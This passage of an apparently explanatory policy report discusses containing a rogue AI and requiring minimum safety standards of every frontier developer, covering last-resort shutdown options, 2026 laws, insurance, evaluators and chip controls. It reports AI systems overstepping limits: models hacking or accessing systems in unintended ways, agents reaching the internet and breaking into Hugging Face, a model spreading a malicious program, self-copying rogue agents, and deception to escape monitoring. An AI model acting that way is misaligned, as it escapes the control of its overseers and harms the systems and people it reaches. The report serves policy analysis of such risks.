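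A careful company cannot lawfully break into a rival's data centre just because its AI has flagged the rival's system as dangerous. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* compares the legal positions a defensive AI could have. An AI working for a private security company could do little outside its clients' own servers. One with police powers could do more, but only within one country and after an attacker had broken the law. One run by an army or intelligence service could act abroad, but at the risk of starting a war.

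Containment also depends on the attitude of the system's owner. A developer that knows it has lost control can ask others for help and give them access to the system, but one that thinks the system is harmless, or wants it to take over, will probably refuse. The least careful developer may be the hardest to help, because it is the least likely to admit that anything is wrong.

Governments could act earlier than companies. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a system of deterrence in which any state that aggressively seeks sole dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. This might stop a reckless national project before its system became too strong. But sabotage could also hit a careful project, since rivals would be responding to the bid for dominance whether or not the AI was safe. A leader that attempted Yudkowsky's pivotal act would give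 other states a strong reason to attack it.

How much a delay matters depends on how fast the system spreads. A system that started as one copy and doubled daily would have 128 copies after a week. If it doubled every six hours and had enough computers to run on, it would have about 268 million. Defenders have acted quickly in some smaller cases. One software library removed an Anthropic model's malicious program after about an hour, though that was too late for some systems.

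### Government planning for loss of control

*Infinite Potential*, from the American research organisation RAND, describes an exercise that tested how officials might respond to a global cyberattack. Participants acted as senior members of the US National Security Council. About a week into the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. By then the agents were spreading through digital infrastructure around the world, and nobody knew their motives. Participants found that they needed reliable attribution of the attack to decide how to deal with other countries. The one-week delay was part of the scenario, so it doesn't show how long a real investigation would take.

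The last-resort options for stopping a rogue AI look poor. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three ways to fight an AI that had already spread worldwide: disabling electronics with a nuclear explosion high above the Earth, shutting down the internet, and releasing a specialized AI against it. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), Vermeer found none of them reliable and warned of catastrophic side effects. One difficulty, according to Vox, is that leading models already run in several data centres and a rogue system could copy itself to more, so killing it might mean shutting down large parts of the internet.

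These findings mainly apply to a late response, when the AI has already spread everywhere. They apply less to a system that defenders catch while it is on a few known servers, where cutting the power might be enough. Detecting the system early is therefore much more valuable than having a more powerful weapon to use later.

Some preparation would be useful whatever caused the emergency. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States build resilience and ways to counter military threats that use AI, instead of concentrating on winning or slowing the race. Resilient infrastructure would also give defenders more time to respond to a misaligned system.

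*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes an internationally coordinated "off switch" as a more direct safeguard. Governments would build the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor dangerous AI activity and halt it on demand. The plan relies on governments agreeing in advance rather than on a careful company's AI defeating a careless company's. American experts were doubtful about large measures even at home. In early 2025, 24 of them assessed 11 kinds of legal and policy measures for RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*. They expressed limited optimism about most, and became more sceptical over three rounds of questions.

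## Minimum safety standards for every developer

Careful developers may not be able to stop a misaligned system once it exists, so it would be safer to make failures rarer at the developer most likely to cause one. A minimum standard does this directly by setting a safety requirement that every developer in its scope must meet. The least careful developer has to change the most to comply, and developers that already meet the standard don't have to change anything.

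In the running example, four careful developers have a 1% risk each and the careless one has 20%, so the total risk is 23.2% if failures are independent. A standard that held every developer to 5% or less would lower the total to 8.7%. Making the other four perfectly safe would lower it only to 20%.

This advantage doesn't depend much on how failures are related. The total risk could be from 20% to 24% without the standard, and from 5% to 9% with it. If only the winner's risk matters and all five developers are equally likely to win, the standard lowers the total risk from 4.8% to 1.8%.

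### When one developer stays outside

Suppose a sixth developer joins the race, also with a 20% risk.

| | Any failure, independent | Winner decides, equal chances |
|---|---|---|
| No standard | 38.5% | 7.3% |
| Standard binds all but the newcomer | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Standard binds all six | 13.3% | 2.3% |

If the newcomer does not follow the standard, the total risk is higher than it was with five developers and no standard. The standard still helps, because the total risk from all six would be even higher without it.

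However, an incomplete standard can backfire if only the winner matters. The five developers that obey it may lose time, which improves the newcomer's chance of winning. That chance starts at one in six. If the standard raised it above about 30%, the world would be safer without the standard.

Legislators cannot simply cap a developer's risk at 5%, because nobody knows how to measure that risk. Instead, they have mostly required things officials can check, such as documents, tests and incident reports.

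### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Developers it binds | Main requirements | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those offering the most capable models in the EU | Testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days | State officials | $1 million per violation |
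| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | State officials | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Mainly large developers | Much the same as New York, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | Outside auditor and state officials | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
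| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Those serving the public in China | Security assessment of services that could influence public opinion | Government | Suspension of the service |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee | Auditor hired by each company | None |

The European rules are the broadest in the West. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by a Washington research institute, finds that they cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law. The EU presumes a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of New York's threshold, and can also designate smaller models as systemic risks. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model, much as the American nuclear regulator can close a plant.

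A code of practice gives developers one way to comply with the EU AI Act. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that refuses the code must still comply with the Act and show in another way that it does.

The three American state laws are very similar. On 6 July, Illinois became the third state to pass one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Its law is the only one of the three that requires independent audits. It also sets rules on the auditors' competence and conflicts of interest (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*). The audits don't begin until 2028, so for now no American law makes a developer submit to an outside check.

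The fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer that barely exceeds the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) lists a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, for a large developer that fails to file New York's compulsory disclosure statement. But New York seems to intend to enforce its law. Its attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit in November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

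It is unclear how long the state laws will last. CSIS describes a December 2025 executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws, and a White House proposal for a light national law that would override them. The federal government has also considered stricter rules. After Anthropic's Mythos model showed in April how well AI could find software flaws, a senior official spoke of releasing such models only "after they've been proven safe". But the order issued in June only set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access.

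### What the White House Accord adds

The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord on 29 September. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a promise to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which several models had done that summer.

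On 3 December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to adopt minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Those standards could set a real minimum if all six companies adopted the same demanding ones. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord has no common auditor and no single testing method, so one company's auditor may accept what another's would reject.

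The Accord includes xAI, which got an F in the Future of Life Institute's index. The other four companies in the bottom five, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not sign. Nor did Microsoft, although its chief executive attended the event, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Signatories can leave or ignore the Accord without a legal penalty.

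### Laws that require a policy, not a level of safety

The biggest weakness of the state laws is that developers choose their own danger thresholds and safeguards. For example, under the text of New York's law published by the State Senate, a large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer sets danger thresholds, reduces risks, protects its model weights and decides whether to release a model, but the developer decides what the thresholds and safeguards are.

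Suppose the law requires AI companies to keep their own safety promises. One company promises not to release a model that could help a novice make a weapon, while another promises only to discuss the danger at a meeting. The first breaks the law if it releases such a model, but the second complies as long as it holds the meeting. A company that promises more therefore risks more fines, which gives lawyers a reason to recommend vague promises.

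Illinois's audits don't fully solve this problem. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the auditor checks compliance with the law's framework requirements. A developer with a weak framework could pass by following it.

These laws can still improve the worst developers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* notes that much of California's law turns practices that major companies already claim to follow into legal duties, so companies that follow them are at less of a disadvantage to those that don't. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had no procedure connecting its danger thresholds to release decisions. New York will require large developers to describe how they review risks and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. A developer with no such review would have to create one or risk a fine for misleading the public.

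### Developers and dangers the laws miss

Size thresholds exempt some of the developers that could pose the greatest risk. New York's law covers only developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it requires a safety framework only from those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A new company could train one of the world's most capable models before earning that much. It would have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date and intended uses, but it wouldn't have to explain how it prevents a catastrophe.

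Efficient training creates a similar gap. Critics of an earlier California bill, SB 1047, worried that a computing threshold could miss smaller models that reach dangerous capabilities through more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek has already matched a leading model with perhaps an eighth of the computing power. A threshold based on tested capabilities would cover such developers, but someone would first have to test their models.

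New York's law covers open-weight models, since it counts making a model available for copying or modification as deployment. The EU exempts some open models from paperwork, but not those it classifies as posing a systemic risk. A regulator can fine the original developer but can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. People who alter those copies may also operate on too small a scale, or be too hard to find, for these laws to restrain them.

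New York's law formally covers foreign developers too, because it applies to any large enough model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. Collecting a fine from a company with no American assets would be much harder. If such a company stopped serving New York, its models could still cause a catastrophe that harmed New Yorkers.

Some of the state's rules apply before a model is released. Large developers must cover internal use in their frameworks and send officials confidential summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months. This is valuable because the worst incidents of 2026 happened during testing. But developers don't have to publish the fuller report on a model until they deploy it, and giving a model to a contractor for testing doesn't count as deployment.

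New York's definition of an incident is also narrow. A stolen model or a loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Deception counts if a model uses it to escape its developer's monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, except in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Otherwise, an incident generally has to involve catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. Most of the year's known break-ins would probably not have qualified. A stronger standard would also require developers to report near misses.

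### Compulsory insurance

A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent very large accidents. Imagine a developer worth $20 billion with a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. Halving that chance would prevent an average of $500 million in damage a year but save the developer only $100 million.

If the law required insurance for the full $100 billion, an accurately priced premium would be about $1 billion a year before the insurer's costs. Halving the risk would then save the developer the whole $500 million. An insurer could also inspect the developer and refuse to cover it, which would work like refusing it a licence.

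Insurance can make companies less careful if the insurer charges them all the same or doesn't monitor them, because an insured company has less to lose from an accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance improves safety only when insurers' efforts to reduce losses outweigh this effect. It cites cases in which insurers spread good practices and audited their clients, and others in which they underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged clients to hide information. Trout recommends a specialized insurer for catastrophic AI risks, ideally one that its policyholders own together. A developer couldn't meet the insurance requirement through an insurer that it alone owns. Trout works for an AI insurance company, so he has an interest in the idea.

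Insurance works for accidents that an insurer could afford to cover. No premium can reflect the full cost of a global catastrophe, because the insurer couldn't pay the claims and might not survive. Compulsory insurance would lower that risk mainly through precautions that also prevent smaller accidents, which insurers would find easier to price because they would have past claims to learn from.

### Evaluators inside companies

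Amodei proposed in September that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, where they could see unreleased models, internal tests and near misses that never appear in published reports. An evaluator reading OpenAI's test records in May might have realized that agents were reaching the internet well before they broke into Hugging Face.

Hosting evaluators would help most at careless companies, which have the least reason to invite them in. Amodei's company has agreed to host them, but under a voluntary scheme other companies can refuse. Evaluators may also get less access than companies promised, and thezvi complains that this has already happened.

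A law could require every developer above some level of capability to admit evaluators, and let a regulator act on what they find. The regulator would have to choose and pay them, perhaps from a charge on the industry, because an evaluator who depends on a company for work has a reason to be lenient. New York already has a way to collect such a charge, since it makes large developers cover the cost of administering its law. The state's new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate AI systems and help officials review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

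Using the same evaluators everywhere would make companies easier to compare, but one evaluator's mistake could then affect several companies, as happened when the testing firm Irregular made one. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce this risk, and the companies could still use common tests.

### Chips, cloud services and international agreement

Training a leading model takes many advanced chips, which come from only a few suppliers. Governments could let those suppliers sell chips or rent computing power only to developers that meet a safety standard. This rule could apply even to new or foreign companies that the state laws don't cover. California's SB 1047 would have placed some duties on computing providers, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

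Governments already control chips for other reasons. Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* reports that in November Trump ordered a crackdown on companies suspected of illegally supplying Nvidia chips to China. The United States and its partners have also promised stronger safeguards against the theft and illicit transfer of AI technology. These measures restrict who can get the technology but don't regulate how carefully they use it, so a careless American developer can buy chips that a careful Chinese developer may be unable to get.

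Chip controls might delay a developer outside the standard, but they work less well once a model exists, because running it takes far less computing power than training it. A condition on cloud services would need support from other countries, because a developer could otherwise rent computing power elsewhere.

An international agreement could close this gap. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 20 companies made voluntary safety commitments, which CSIS counts among the lightest of the nine frameworks it compares. Later summits have focused more on investment and adoption than on safety. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the leading developers even if no other country joined, but each government would need a way to check what the other's companies were training. Each would also have to value the agreement more than the advantage of breaking it.

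### Objections to a uniform minimum

Developers may treat a minimum standard as all they need to do. If the four careful developers in the example relaxed their precautions to match a 5% standard, and all five ended up at a 5% risk each, the total risk would be 22.6%, and almost all of the gain from the standard would disappear.

New York law makes such a retreat more visible by requiring a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. That may deter some companies, but the leading developers weakened their pledges in 2025 and 2026 even though they knew critics would notice. A demanding minimum standard could instead make some of them stricter. Anthropic's policy releases it from a duty to delay if a close competitor is careless, and it could no longer use that exemption if the law made every competitor show that its risks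 were contained.

Smaller companies worry that standards protect large ones. A company with thousands of employees can afford compliance staff more easily than a new rival can, and it may also help write the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that leading AI companies met federal officials in August to discuss regulating frontier models, and that smaller developers are unhappy that the resulting rules are private.

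Exempting small companies would protect competition, but it would also exempt the careless newcomer that undoes much of the standard's benefit. It would be better to base the requirements on what a model can do, publish them, and give smaller developers free access to tests. A company that still couldn't afford basic precautions for a very dangerous model shouldn't build such a model.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, may deter AI companies from agreeing on joint standards or pauses. He suggests legal protection for genuine safety work. A minimum set by a government would largely avoid this problem, and it would give the leading companies less power over their rivals than a standard that companies set among themselves.

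Officials could also impose a mistaken standard on everyone. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favours compulsory transparency as a starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. If every developer used the same method, a single flaw in it could cause failures at all of them. In the five-developer example, though, the standard would be worse than no standard only if it had more than about a 16% chance of causing a catastrophe by itself. Most mistakes would be less serious, such as requiring a useless test. The greater danger is that developers and officials would trust the standard too much and stop looking for problems it missed. Legislators can reduce this danger by revising the standard often and by allowing other methods that developers can show are at least as safe.

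Finally, a safety standard may not slow the race. The Accord doesn't limit speed, and in Gan's model companies race just as fast under it, because each still gains as much from speeding up. But a standard can remove some of the reward for carelessness. By the earlier rough estimate, a developer could gain nearly two months a year by skipping monitoring and halts. Requiring every developer to take these precautions would remove that advantage.

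Slowing the leaders would take a stronger rule, such as making each developer pass an outside safety check before it used a new model to help build the next one. Legislators have shown little interest in such rules. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but CSIS finds no such requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York.
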